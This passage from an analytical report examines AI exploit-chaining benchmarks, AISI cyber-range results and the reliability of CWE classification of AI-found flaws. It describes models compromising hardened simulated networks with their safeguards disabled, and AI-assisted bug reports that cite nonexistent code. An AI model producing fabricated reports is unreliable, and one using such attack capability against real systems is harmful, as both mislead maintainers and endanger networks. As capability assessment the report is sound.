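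The benchmark is weaker evidence about exploit chains in the strict sense. Each task starts from one known flaw, so the score mainly measures how well a model can use that flaw to gain several abilities. An agent that does this well can link the steps of an attack, but it hasn't necessarily shown that it can find the separate vulnerabilities a longer attack would need.

OpenAI reports that two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 100 per cent and 78.5 per cent on the original test. The test's 41 flaws were public, and OpenAI worried that the models might have seen relevant material in training. It therefore built another version from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. During that test, Astra found two previously unreported flaws and used both in an exploit chain. This is closer to the ability the chaining view describes, because Astra discovered some of the links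 itself.

In ExploitGym, a related benchmark, models more often used something other than the assigned flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained unauthorised code execution in 226 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. In 69 of these, it used a path other than the vulnerability it was given. But the standard version of ExploitGym switches off several defences that are much of the reason attackers need to combine flaws.

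### Attacks on simulated networks

After compromising one computer at a company, an attacker usually still has to find the valuable data, collect passwords and move from machine to machine until they find an account with enough rights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can do this in simulated networks called cyber ranges.

Some steps in these tests, such as exploring the network or using a password found on another machine, may not exploit a flaw in any product. A 32-step attack is therefore not an exploit chain of 32 vulnerabilities. The tests measure more broadly whether a model can keep a long attack going when each step depends on earlier ones.

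The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, covers an attack from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version did better, completing 6 of 10 attempts.

That network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The designers had also arranged hosts and vulnerabilities into a route through the network. A model could succeed by finding and following that route, which is easier than discovering an unplanned combination of flaws that works.

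In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from a much harder range. The range is a more secure network with no deliberately planted route.

| | The Last Ones (April 2026) | Zero Energy (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with automated protection on its computers |
| Route | Planted, with 32 steps | None planted |
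| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None |
| Best result | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |
| Comparison | Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt |
| Time | About 20 hours for a person, by the institute's estimate | Median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168 |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The institute spent five months designing and building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models started with access to the network but no username or password. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research department.

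Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, though its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The models' methods are more relevant to the chaining view than their success rate. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. When a tool they needed was missing or broken, they built or repaired it. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

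An error in the setup made the task easier than the designers had intended. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. This spared them part of the work of gaining the first foothold in an exploit chain. The later stages still required them to overcome the defences on the internal systems.

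Other conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking requests, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the same products. An important set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so success didn't necessarily require zero-days.

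In other ways, a real company might be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which was small and tidy, with no real users to deceive and no forgotten old servers. Zorz also notes that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could have improved the results. The test supports the claim that models can now assemble long attacks on hardened systems cheaply, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed on a real network.

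### What skilled attackers could already do

People were chaining flaws long before language models could. In 2012 a researcher known as Pinkie Pie won $60,000 in a Google contest by combining six bugs to break out of Chrome's sandbox. Google's current V8 contest offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in ExploitBench. A sceptic can fairly say that AI is now used for work people already did and hasn't changed what is possible.

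Some evidence suggests that models can now go beyond what specialists would attempt. For one V8 flaw, the exploits people had published worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview produced one that worked almost every time. The plan behind it was not new to human experts. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit for the flaw, and they "quickly dismissed" it as too complex.

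The effort an attack takes is central to the chaining view. Carlini and colleagues argue that defences that work mainly by making attacks tedious will protect less when a model can do that work quickly. They report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for a remote attack and had a working exploit the next morning. If that becomes common, many more people will be able to attempt attacks that used to need a specialist team.

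Anthropic distinguishes these defences from "hard barriers", in which it includes random memory placement. Its own kernel examples make the distinction look less clear, since the model got past random placement by finding a second flaw. The model still had to find that flaw, however, and the combined defences stopped its remote attacks on Linux. A barrier of this kind fails when another suitable flaw is available, so its strength depends partly on how easily an attacker can search for one.

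A more serious objection is that the simulated networks had no defenders. Every extra step in an attack gives somebody another chance to notice it. On Zero Energy, a typical successful run lasted most of a day, which would give an alert security team time to disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password. But many organisations have no such team on duty at night, and models may learn to work faster or more quietly. The published tests don't show how often either side would win. An attacker who fails may also be able to try again with little effort.

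Chaining also matters less for much ordinary software, such as a payroll website, where one serious flaw may be a greater threat than an elaborate combination. A command injection flaw like the one in BeyondTrust's remote-access product can let an attacker run commands directly, and a missing permission check can expose a hospital's records on its own. The strongest evidence that chaining matters comes from browsers and operating systems, where decades of defensive work have made single flaws less useful.

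The type of a flaw can still matter, even in browsers and operating systems. Attackers usually rely on memory errors to read a program's memory, write to it and take control of its execution, so a memory-safe language can remove the flaws they might use for several steps of an exploit chain. Fixing one vulnerability breaks only the chains that need it, and an attacker who can search easily for flaws may find a replacement.

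## What counts as a new weakness type

People can agree about exactly what went wrong in a program and still disagree about whether it is a new type of weakness. The more detailed the categories, the more likely a flaw is to count as new. CWE has both broad and narrow categories, and much of the dispute between the conservative view and the bold one is about which level of detail to use.

### The same flaw at four levels

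The CWE list has ten top-level categories, called Pillars, according to the guide *Risk Based Prioritization*. MITRE's *Complete Weakness Hierarchy* places 954 of the 956 weaknesses in version 5.0 under these Pillars. A flaw that was new at the top level would need an eleventh Pillar.

The Pillar CWE-284, improper access control, is broad enough to cover both the missing permission check in OpenEMR and a chip that gives anyone with a cable access to its debugging port. GCVE's *Improper Access Control* links 11,419 vulnerabilities to this label, even though MITRE discourages its use. One is a 2025 flaw in Netwrix Directory Manager, which put sensitive information into data that it sent to logged-in users. CWE has a much closer entry, CWE-201, "Insertion of Sensitive Information Into Sent Data". A new kind of flaw could have received the same Pillar label, and nobody reading the totals would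 have noticed.

Lower levels are more informative. Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory when the password is no longer needed. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, finds that nothing reads that memory again and removes the overwriting as wasted work, so the password stays in memory. The Pillar for this flaw is CWE-710, "Improper Adherence to Coding Standards", which gives a developer almost no help. Two Classes narrow it to automatic optimisations that break a security assumption. The Base entry, CWE-733, specifies that a compiler made the change. The Variant, CWE-14, specifies that the removed code was clearing a buffer, so a developer knows what to look for.

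AISLE's system found a Mattermost flaw involving previews of private messages. The flaw is a good test of what counts as a new weakness type because it was one of the loosest matches to existing CWE entries among the AI-found flaws. The matches below are not official labels.

| Level | Closest entry | Is the flaw new at this level? |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-284, improper access control | No |
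| Class | CWE-863, incorrect authorization | No |
| Base | CWE-524, use of a cache containing sensitive information | Debatable; the entry covers stored copies that the wrong people can read, but not specifically people who have lost permission |
| Variant | None that mentions chat previews | Yes |

A Variant called "message preview remains readable after a user leaves a private channel" would be detailed enough, because it would specify a behaviour, a resource and a technology. But by that standard almost every flaw in a chat program could have its own entry, and developers would get the same advice each time, which is to check permission whenever somebody reads copied data, not only when the program copies it.

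MITRE's *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form* describes the guidelines for choosing a level of abstraction as "not well-defined" and says the team generally prefers proposals at Base level. MITRE's *Major Discussion Points for CWE Content* lists the splitting and merging of entries as a recurring question, along with entries specific to one programming language or kind of resource.

The choice of level also changes how common a known type appears. MITRE (2025) counted 219 vulnerabilities under CWE-269, improper privilege management, in the data for that year's Top 25. Including those filed under the more specific entries beneath CWE-269 would have raised the count to 633.

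### How an entry gets onto the list

Anyone can propose a new weakness through a web form. MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* asks for contact details, a description, related weaknesses and references. The proposal then goes through four stages, which MITRE's *Guidelines for Content Submissions* divides into 18 phases.

In the first stage, the CWE team acknowledges the proposal, opens a discussion page for it in a shared GitHub repository, and checks whether it is within the list's scope. The team and the submitter try to resolve any problems before the team accepts or rejects the idea. In the second stage, the submitter fills in more than ten further fields, such as likely harms, remedies and examples of faulty code. The team then assigns a number and edits the entry. In the last stage, the team publishes the entry in a new version of the list. MITRE releases three or four versions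 a year.

The most important requirement is that an entry describe a mistake. CWE-1427, the prompt injection entry, qualifies because it describes a mistake in how a product builds its prompts. "Attackers can make a chatbot ignore its rules" would not qualify because it describes an attack. Submitters should also list several real vulnerabilities if they know of any, place the weakness under an existing one or suggest how to fill the gap if none fits, and propose remedies more specific than "validate inputs".

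Some of these requirements make unfamiliar weaknesses harder to add. MITRE warns that a proposal may take longer if it needs original research or highly specialised knowledge, with newly discovered weaknesses as the main example. A proposal in a less developed part of the list may also force MITRE to reorganise other entries. An unfamiliar logic flaw could be much harder to place than a minor variation on a buffer overflow, because the entries for memory errors and injection already have a stable structure.

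Working groups can speed up the process by supplying the missing expertise. MITRE's *News & Events* (2024) describes one formed to find and fix gaps in the list's coverage of AI, and another on root-cause mapping, whose founders included Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. In September 2026 MITRE announced a broader group to bring together its work on software, hardware and AI.

### A chip that differs from its simulation

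CWE-1461, "Hardware Simulation/Synthesis Mismatch", is the best-documented recent example of a gap in the CWE that led to a new entry. Engineers describe a chip in a language that resembles computer code. They test this description in a simulator, and a synthesis tool converts it into circuits. Sometimes the two tools interpret the description differently.

An invented example shows how that can cause a vulnerability. A chip identifies its users by two-digit codes. Ordinary users have 00 or 01, and only the administrator, who has 10, may read a secret key. Nobody is supposed to have 11. The designer makes the chip refuse access by default, lists the three valid codes, and adds an instruction telling the synthesis tool that no other code can occur.

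The simulator treats that instruction as a comment, so code 11 gets the default and the chip refuses access. But the synthesis tool uses it to simplify the circuit, and the simplest circuit that correctly handles the three valid codes grants access whenever the first digit is 1. On the real chip, an attacker who can send code 11 gets the key, even though the design passed every test in simulation.

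According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), a working group of 26 people developed the entry. They came from chip and engineering companies such as Intel, NXP and Siemens, and from universities, MITRE and NIST. The group settled the entry's scope and its relationship to existing entries, and added examples, detection methods and remedies. The closest parallel in software is CWE-733, where a compiler removes a protection that the source code contains. A separate hardware entry is still useful because a chip designer needs different advice, such as testing the synthesised circuit as well as the original description.

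MITRE describes this work as turning "an identified coverage gap" into practical knowledge. Chip engineers had known about such mismatches for decades, so the gap was in the CWE list. A new CWE entry in 2026 is therefore not evidence that anyone discovered the mistake that year.

### The list's growth since 2018

If AI were exposing many new types of weakness, the CWE list might grow faster. The table gives its size at selected releases.

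| Version | Release | Weaknesses | Some of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | March 2018 | 716 | |
| 4.0 | February 2020 | 840 | |
| 4.13 | October 2023 | 934 | A Class for incorrect initialization |
| 4.14 | Early 2024 | 938 | Four entries on processor flaws |
| 4.16 | November 2024 | 940 | Prompt injection |
| 4.17 | April 2025 | 943 | |
| 4.20 | April 2026 | 944 | No new weaknesses in this release |
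| 5.0 | October 2026 | 956 | Simulation/synthesis mismatch |

The CWE list gained 124 weaknesses in the two years to February 2020, but only 22 in the three years to October 2026. Over those three years, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed annually more than doubled. On the face of it, this favours the conservative view.

However, the size of the list is a poor measure of discovery, whether or not the list is growing. Much of the earlier growth came from a wider scope. In MITRE (2019), the CWE Program asked for experts to help it understand common hardware weaknesses. Version 4.3 later added 20 hardware weaknesses and six software ones, according to MITRE. The list also contains entries that are not discoveries, such as CWE-1113, "Inappropriate Comment Style". Some additions only reorganise existing entries. According to MITRE (2023), the one new weakness in version 4.13 was a Class created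 as a common parent for five more specific entries.

A single CWE release that adds no weaknesses also means little. Before the surge in AI discoveries, the update described in MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.7 and Version 4.8* raised the total by only one.

Someone who holds the bold view could point instead to version 5.0, which came out during the surge and raised the total by 12 in six months, compared with ten over the previous two and a half years. The timing is suggestive, but it supports the bold view only if the additions came from AI-found flaws. MITRE's announcement gives the origin of only one new weakness, CWE-1461, which it credits to the hardware working group. It is unclear whether any of the others began with an AI-found flaw. Some may have come from existing advice to programmers, since the same release added a view based on a secure coding guide for Python.

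The number of additions is slightly uncertain. MITRE says it added 16 weaknesses and retired three, which should have brought the total number of weaknesses to 957, but the total is 956. The total number of entries also fits 15 additions better than 16.

A weakness type that AI discovered could enter the CWE list with no obvious sign of its origin, because MITRE asks submitters for examples of real vulnerabilities but not how anyone found them. The only clue might be a reference to the original announcement. Researchers who want to test whether AI is finding new kinds of weakness would learn more by tracing each new entry back to its first examples than by counting entries.

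### Slow admission and the Spectre flaws

The strongest reply to the growth figures is that MITRE may take years to add a new type. Researchers disclosed the Spectre processor flaws in January 2018, but MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.13 and Version 4.14* lists four entries for such flaws, CWE-1420 to CWE-1423, among the additions of early 2024.

All four concern "transient execution", the work a processor does early on a guess and discards if the guess was wrong. CWE-1420 covers the general problem of discarded work leaving traces that reveal secrets. The other three describe particular causes. CWE-1423, for example, applies when programs share the part of the processor that makes the guesses, so one program can influence the guesses the processor makes for another.

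Spectre is a slightly weaker example of delay than the dates suggest, because analysts had some way to label these flaws before 2024. Version 4.13 already contained CWE-1342, which covers information left behind after transient execution. CWE-1037, which covers processors that undermine a protection by optimising a program, is also older than the four new entries. But analysts still lacked entries that separated the causes well enough to guide a chip designer.

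Prompt injection got its entry much faster, about five months after a researcher submitted it and 18 months after the paper the entry cites described attacks on real products. MITRE had an AI working group by then, and describing the mistake didn't require detailed knowledge of how processors work.

Going by these two cases, an unfamiliar mistake that an AI system found in mid-2026 could have an entry by the end of the year, or it might wait until 2032. The lack of a wave of AI-discovered types in version 5.0 is therefore weak evidence that no such wave exists. But the delay doesn't show that new types are waiting to be added. Supporters of the bold view still need to describe the missing mistakes, which they can do in a research paper or a blog post without waiting for MITRE. Spectre had a name and a detailed public explanation long before it had its own CWE entries.

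Proposals in MITRE's repository would be an earlier sign of new weakness types than published entries. If AI agents were finding many mistakes that analysts couldn't label, we would expect more proposals about them, especially proposals that MITRE had accepted in principle but not finished editing. A rise in proposals alone would be less convincing, since AI also makes proposals easier to write.

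### Recording a difference without a new entry

Version 5.0 also makes the number of entries a less reliable guide to what people have learned, because its new data format, Schema 8.0, gives MITRE more ways to describe differences between weaknesses without adding entries.

| Addition | What it records | How it could apply here |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | The aspects of a weakness that an entry specifies, such as its behaviour or the resource it affects, and the aspects in which two related entries differ | CWE-1427 could differ from its parent, command injection, in the technology involved |
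| Technical_Nuance | A short explanation of a finer technical point | CWE-863 could explain that stored copies may remain readable after someone loses permission |
| Overlaps | A relationship between entries that partly cover the same ground | Missing authorization and CWE-639, which both fit the OpenEMR flaw, could have this link |

The last column contains suggestions, not changes that MITRE has made.

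MITRE could already use an entry's description or notes to explain small differences between entries. The new format puts these differences in labelled fields that software can search and compare. An analyst could, in principle, find all pairs of entries that differ only in the resource they affect and ask whether the list needs both. MITRE expects overlaps to be uncommon, although it acknowledges in its notes on the hierarchy that weaknesses are hard to divide into mutually exclusive categories, partly because several can combine in one vulnerability.

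A nuance doesn't have its own CWE number, so a CVE record labelled CWE-863 would not show which nuance applied. If AI systems found a thousand flaws like the one in Mattermost, MITRE could improve its explanation of CWE-863, but the statistics would show only more incorrect authorization. Leaving nuances unnumbered might be right for developers, but it would hide a pattern that researchers would want to see.

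The change will also take time to reach users. MITRE released version 4.21 alongside 5.0 for tools that still need the older format. Some of the new information appears in 4.21 only as supplementary notes or in reduced form.

### Four tests for a new type

A fair comparison of the views needs a standard that doesn't depend on whether MITRE has finished its paperwork. One reasonable standard is to call a weakness type new when it passes four tests:

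1. It describes a mistake, not an attack, a harm or a method of searching.
2. No Base or Variant entry described the mistake when it came to light, even after an analyst traced the causes back as far as the evidence allowed.
3. Preventing or detecting it requires different advice from the advice for the closest existing entry.
4. It occurs in at least two products that don't share the faulty code or design.

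The second test excludes Pillars and Classes because they are so broad that almost any flaw can fit under one. The third stops people from creating a new type for every product. It also follows from MITRE's definition of a Base weakness, which must have enough detail to support specific methods of detection and prevention. A CWE chain would count as new only if developers needed advice about the combination that the separate entries didn't provide. By that standard the PHP memory-limit flaw is not new, because the existing advice on cleaning up after errors and initializing data already covers both steps.

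The bold view includes the further claim that an AI system revealed the type before people had described it. The table applies the second, third and fourth tests, and a test of this claim, to the main candidates. The loyalty-points flaw is an invented example in which a shop lets customers keep their points after a refund.

| Candidate | No close entry at the time | Needs different advice | Occurs in unrelated products | AI revealed the type |
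|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor bypass | No, CWE-304 fits | No | Yes | No |
| Mattermost previews | Debatable | No | Probably | No |
| Loyalty points after a refund | Yes | Debatable | Probably | No |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulation/synthesis mismatch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spectre | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Yes, if the type is new |

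Three candidates clearly pass the tests for a new type, but people described all three first. The AI-found flaws in Mattermost and the two-factor tool fail those tests because advice that already existed would have prevented them.

Prompt injection is the most debatable of the three candidates that pass. MITRE points out that CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, so the difference between data and instructions matters less in CWE than it does to many AI researchers. Someone who accepts that argument could classify prompt injection as ordinary command injection, but it still passes the third test because the main remedy for SQL injection doesn't work against it.

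Whether the loyalty-points flaw counts as a new type depends on how general a CWE entry's advice should be. "Reverse every benefit when you reverse a sale" is more specific than anything in CWE's entries on authorization or the order of steps, and it could help the developers of many shops. A critic could reply that this is a business rule, not a programming rule, and that a list of every such rule would be endless. The case for a Base entry will be much stronger if AI agents find the same error in dozens of unrelated shops. People had already described flaws of this kind, so AI's contribution would be to show that the mistake is common enough to deserve an entry.

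Only the cryptographic discoveries could still fully support the bold view. They would pass the second and third tests only if the unpublished work reveals a design mistake that has not been described before and that designers could learn to avoid.

The fourth test is the easiest to criticise, because a mistake could be new and still have turned up in only one product, particularly if an AI system found it recently. Such a mistake should count as a candidate until someone has looked for it elsewhere. AI agents could make that search much quicker, since a person can describe the suspected mistake and have them check hundreds of projects.

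## How far CWE labels and AI credits can be trusted

Almost every count in this debate depends on a vulnerability's CWE label and on whether an AI system is credited with finding it, and either record can be wrong. If analysts give an unfamiliar flaw a familiar label, the view that AI is finding new instances of known weaknesses looks stronger than it should. If a researcher doesn't mention using AI, the flaw is counted as a human find, which makes AI and human finds look more alike than they are.

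### From a report to a label

To classify a flaw carefully, someone has to reproduce it, check that nobody has already reported it, trace the symptom back to the mistake that caused it, and choose the most specific CWE entry that MITRE allows. Someone else then has to review the choice.

Tracing the cause takes the most skill. The public description of CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, mentions only a "heap buffer overflow", which could be a read or a write. The record uses the label CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. But Nong and colleagues point out that a memory checker reported a read, and the patch adds a missing end marker so that Vim stops reading in time. The better label is therefore CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. An analyst could also trace the read back to the missing marker and choose CWE-170, which covers text without a proper end marker.

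When an AI system reports a flaw, people and machines typically divide the work as follows.

| Step | Who usually does it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | The AI system supplies a triggering input, and the finder's staff and the maintainer run it | The evidence is made up, or the bug does no harm |
| Remove duplicates | The finder checks its own reports, and the maintainer or CNA checks everyone else's | Several AI systems report the same flaw |
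| Trace the cause | The AI system proposes a cause, and the maintainer confirms it while writing the patch | The analysis stops at the crash |
| Choose the CWE entry | The CNA, sometimes starting from a model's suggestion | The label names the harm, or is too broad |
| Review the label | NVD analysts, but only for priority records | Nobody checks |

The first two steps now take up much of the time. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI discovery in July, and more than 700 people registered. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described AI-assisted reports that refer to files and functions that don't exist in the project. Other participants said that obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, but that a polished report could still be wrong and took a lot of work to check. Several said the volume of reports was forcing their teams to fix flaws first and evaluate them later.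 Teams can then easily neglect the label, because a patch works equally well whatever the label is.

AI tools find vulnerabilities in abandoned projects, which have no maintainer to consult, so a "CNA of last resort" may have to issue the record. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that these organisations may have to make decisions with incomplete technical information.

### A reused nonce

CVE-2026-26014 shows how a label can describe the harm instead of the mistake that caused it. The flaw is in Pion DTLS, a library that encrypts network traffic. One of its encryption methods, AES-GCM, hides each message and adds a tag for detecting changes. The method needs a nonce, a number the program must use only once with a given key.

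According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26014* (2026), the library chose its nonces at random. Random nonces eventually repeat. An attacker who captures two messages with the same key and nonce may be able to work out the key that protects the tags, and then forge messages.

The attacker can forge messages because the library used a nonce twice, which leaked the authentication key. CWE-323, "Reusing a Nonce, Key Pair in Encryption", describes that mistake. A developer who looks it up learns to make sure nonces never repeat, for example by using a counter.

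The official record has a different label, CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), which describes what the attacker obtains. MITRE discourages its use as a label. Nong and colleagues call it an NVD label, but CVE Program's *CVE-2026-26014* (2026) shows that GitHub supplied it when issuing the record. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26014* (2026) has CWE-323 for the same flaw. Using Red Hat's data instead of the official record would therefore add a case to a researcher's count of cryptographic misuse.

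### An audit of 15,556 labels

Nong and colleagues used a tool they call CWEAgent to measure how common such errors are. They had a language model write a structured profile of each of the 842 CWE entries that MITRE allowed as labels. Each profile describes the weakness's root cause, its trigger conditions and the safety rule it breaks, and lists similar weaknesses that the entry doesn't cover. The researchers used these profiles instead of training the tool on NVD labels, because it would then have learned the mistakes they wanted to find.

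For each vulnerability, one AI agent reads the description, the advisory, the patch and the code, and writes a profile in a standard format. A second agent narrows the 842 entries to a short list and scores each candidate against the evidence. If the result is uncertain, it asks the first agent for more evidence, up to three times. Finally, a model from a different company compares the tool's choice with the existing label and judges whether that label is defensible.

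The researchers tested the tool on 100 vulnerabilities whose labels two of them had independently judged clearly right. It chose the same label for 85 and a defensible one for another seven. The small model that runs the agents got only 46 right when it answered from a single prompt, so gathering and comparing evidence helped a great deal. The tool presumably does worse on ambiguous cases. In a separate test with 100 disputed labels, the judging model was right 90 per cent of the time and caught 42 of the 50 wrong labels.

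The team then ran the tool on 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed between 2017 and 2026.

| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The label matches the tool's choice exactly | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The label overlaps with the tool's choice, for example because it is broader | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| The label is defensible on another reading, for example because it names an effect of the mistake | 990 | 6.36% |
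| The evidence contradicts the label | 564 | 3.63% |
| The label is right and the tool is wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

By this count, about 65 per cent of the labels were right, including 15.30 per cent where the tool was wrong. Another 31.37 per cent were defensible, bringing the total that were at least defensible to about 96 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that half the labels are bad.

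Two of the researchers checked by hand all 564 labels that the judging model had contradicted, and confirmed that 434 were wrong, or 2.8 per cent of all labels. This check removed false alarms but couldn't find wrong labels that the model had missed. If the model missed them at the same rate as in the test, the true number would be around 520, or 3.3 per cent.

Nong and colleagues also conclude that labels have become worse over time, but their evidence is rather weak. The share of contradicted labels rose from 1.0 per cent for 2017 to 6.1 per cent for 2019. It has since stayed between 2.9 and 4.8 per cent, and was 3.1 per cent for 2026. They also cite a growing share of labels that are neither exact nor defensible, but those figures match the share of cases in which the label was right and the tool was wrong. The surge in disclosures has not made open-source labels visibly less accurate.

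The audit covers only open-source flaws with a public fix on GitHub. Labels for closed products, where outsiders can't read the code or the patch, could be better or worse.

### Memory errors and nested labels

The labels for memory errors are less exact than those for injection flaws, although most are still defensible.

| Existing label | Exact | Exact or defensible | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
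| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 89% | 93% | 2% |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 84% | 90% | 3% |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 78% | 92% | 2% |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 47% | 88% | 6% |
| CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow | 44% | 80% | 12% |
| CWE-416, use after free | 22% | 93% | 3% |

Memory errors are harder to label consistently than SQL injection, partly because several CWE entries can fit the same memory error, whereas SQL injection has a distinctive name that reports usually mention. The simplified CWE view that NVD analysts use adds to the problem by replacing CWE-122 with the broader CWE-787.

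Labelling errors matter much less for families of weakness than for individual types. Labels for memory-buffer errors as a group were exact or defensible 91 per cent of the time, the same rate as for the group that contains most injection flaws. The labels are therefore fairly safe evidence that AI finds more memory corruption than injection, but not that it finds more out-of-bounds writes than reads, because labelling a read as a write was the only mistake that recurred often among the 434 confirmed errors. The same confusion could affect the 45 writes and five reads on Anthropic's dashboard, because memory checkers report both as "heap-buffer-overflow".

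In four-fifths of the confirmed errors, the label was for a weakness in a different category from the correct one. That is about 350 records, or 2.2 per cent of the total. Some of these wrong labels would still fall within the broad family of memory corruption, because the researchers' categories are narrower. There are too few of these errors to explain the gap that Securin found.

Vague labels are probably a bigger problem for comparisons of families. About 16 per cent of the records had a label that MITRE discourages or prohibits. Three of these labels (CWE-20, improper input validation; CWE-200, information exposure; and CWE-400, resource exhaustion) account for 1,223 records, or 8 per cent, and are too vague to place a flaw in a family. A flaw labelled CWE-20 could be a buffer overflow or an injection flaw. A researcher has to guess the family or leave the flaw out, and either choice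 can distort the comparison if vague labels are more common in one family than another.

The audit is least informative about access-control and logic flaws. Only 18 per cent of the authorization labels were exact, but in 51 per cent of those cases the tool was wrong and the label was right, so the low figure mostly shows that the tool handles authorization poorly. One confirmed error is the prohibited label CWE-840, "Business Logic Errors", on a flaw in froxlor, a server management program. The patch shows an ordinary mistake, since the program had failed to check a language setting.

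Label quality also depends on who issued the record. Exact matches ranged from 84 per cent for the security company Wordfence to 39 per cent for Red Hat, with GitHub at 46 per cent. Wordfence specialises in WordPress, where injection flaws are common and easy to label, so part of its lead probably comes from the flaws it handles. But if AI-found flaws mostly reach the catalogue through one organisation and other flaws through another, some of the difference in their labels will come from the organisations' labelling habits.

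### Labels chosen by a model

With more than 100,000 disclosures in a year, automatic labelling is attractive. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (Mosievskiy, 2026) describes a small language model that assigns a vulnerability one of 205 CWE entries based on its description. To create the training data, Mosievskiy had Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel nearly 319,000 descriptions for about $395, then trained the classifier on 234,770 of them.

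The model assigned the right label to 87.4 per cent of 27,780 test descriptions, but its macro F1 score was only 60.7 per cent. The F1 score for each weakness type combines the share of that type's flaws that the model labelled correctly with the share of its uses of that label that were correct. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, with every type given equal weight however common it is.

Suppose, for example, that 900 of 1,000 flaws are cross-site scripting and the other 100 are split equally among ten rare types. A program that labels every flaw as cross-site scripting is right 90 per cent of the time, but its macro F1 is about 9 per cent because it scores zero on ten of the eleven types.

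Mosievskiy's classifier is far better than that, but it has a similar tendency. It scored below 30 per cent on 32 of its 205 types, nearly all of which had fewer than ten test examples. The test was easier than real work because it included only descriptions to which Claude and the NVD gave the same label. On an outside benchmark without that filter, accuracy was 75.6 per cent, or 86.5 per cent when a slightly broader or narrower entry counted as correct.

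The classifier's most serious limitation for identifying new types of weakness is its fixed list of 205 CWE entries, about a fifth of the full list. It has no "none of these" option, so a flaw of any other type gets the closest of those 205 labels. If MITRE used this classifier to label every flaw disclosed in 2026, MITRE would find no new types even if some existed.

Letting a model write any CWE number, instead of choosing from a list of common ones, helps only a little with less common types. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) describes such a model, trained on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested on 36,325 from 2024. It labelled 70.9 per cent of the test records correctly, but only 7.0 per cent of the 3,023 with less common types. A simpler system that could choose only from the 100 most common types got none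 of those 3,023 right.

Summers told Help Net Security that a language model trained on abstract or incorrect labels tends to reproduce them, "just faster and at scale", and that models, like inexperienced people, sometimes confuse the outcome of a vulnerability with its cause. If a model gives a flaw a familiar label and that label enters the database, a later model trained on it may learn to treat similar flaws as familiar too.

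These tools can still be useful if people don't treat their answers as final. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the CVE Program's forum that models detect vulnerable code better than they identify the exact weakness. They often get the right family but the wrong entry within it, and Okeke suggested using them to narrow the choices. A tool that reports its confidence, as CWEAgent does, could also help find new types of weakness, because a cluster of similar flaws with low scores against every entry would be worth an expert's review.

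### Fewer second opinions

NIST decided in April 2026 to stop trying to examine every record, which removed a check on many of these labels. Dixit and colleagues explain that records outside its priority groups now get the status "Lowest Priority – not scheduled for immediate enrichment". An AI-found flaw in a minor open-source library may therefore keep whatever label the CNA gave it.

Nong and colleagues found that the record for CVE-2026-28211 had the wrong label. The vulnerable program ran Python code that an attacker had hidden in a log file. The label was for injection into database queries, although the program sent no query to a database. NIST had not scheduled the record for further work, so the label stayed.

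But NVD analysts also introduced errors. The record for CVE-2024-42477 was published with the correct label, an out-of-bounds read. Three days later, NVD analysts added a second label, for failing to release memory, which the evidence doesn't support. For another flaw, the CNA correctly chose improper authentication, but the NVD chose missing authentication. Fewer NVD reviews will therefore leave some mistakes uncorrected but prevent others.

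The decision may have a larger effect on comparisons between groups of flaws. Analysts still prioritize flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and check their labels a second time, but they no longer do this for most other flaws. So a difference in weakness types between the two groups could come partly from the second check.

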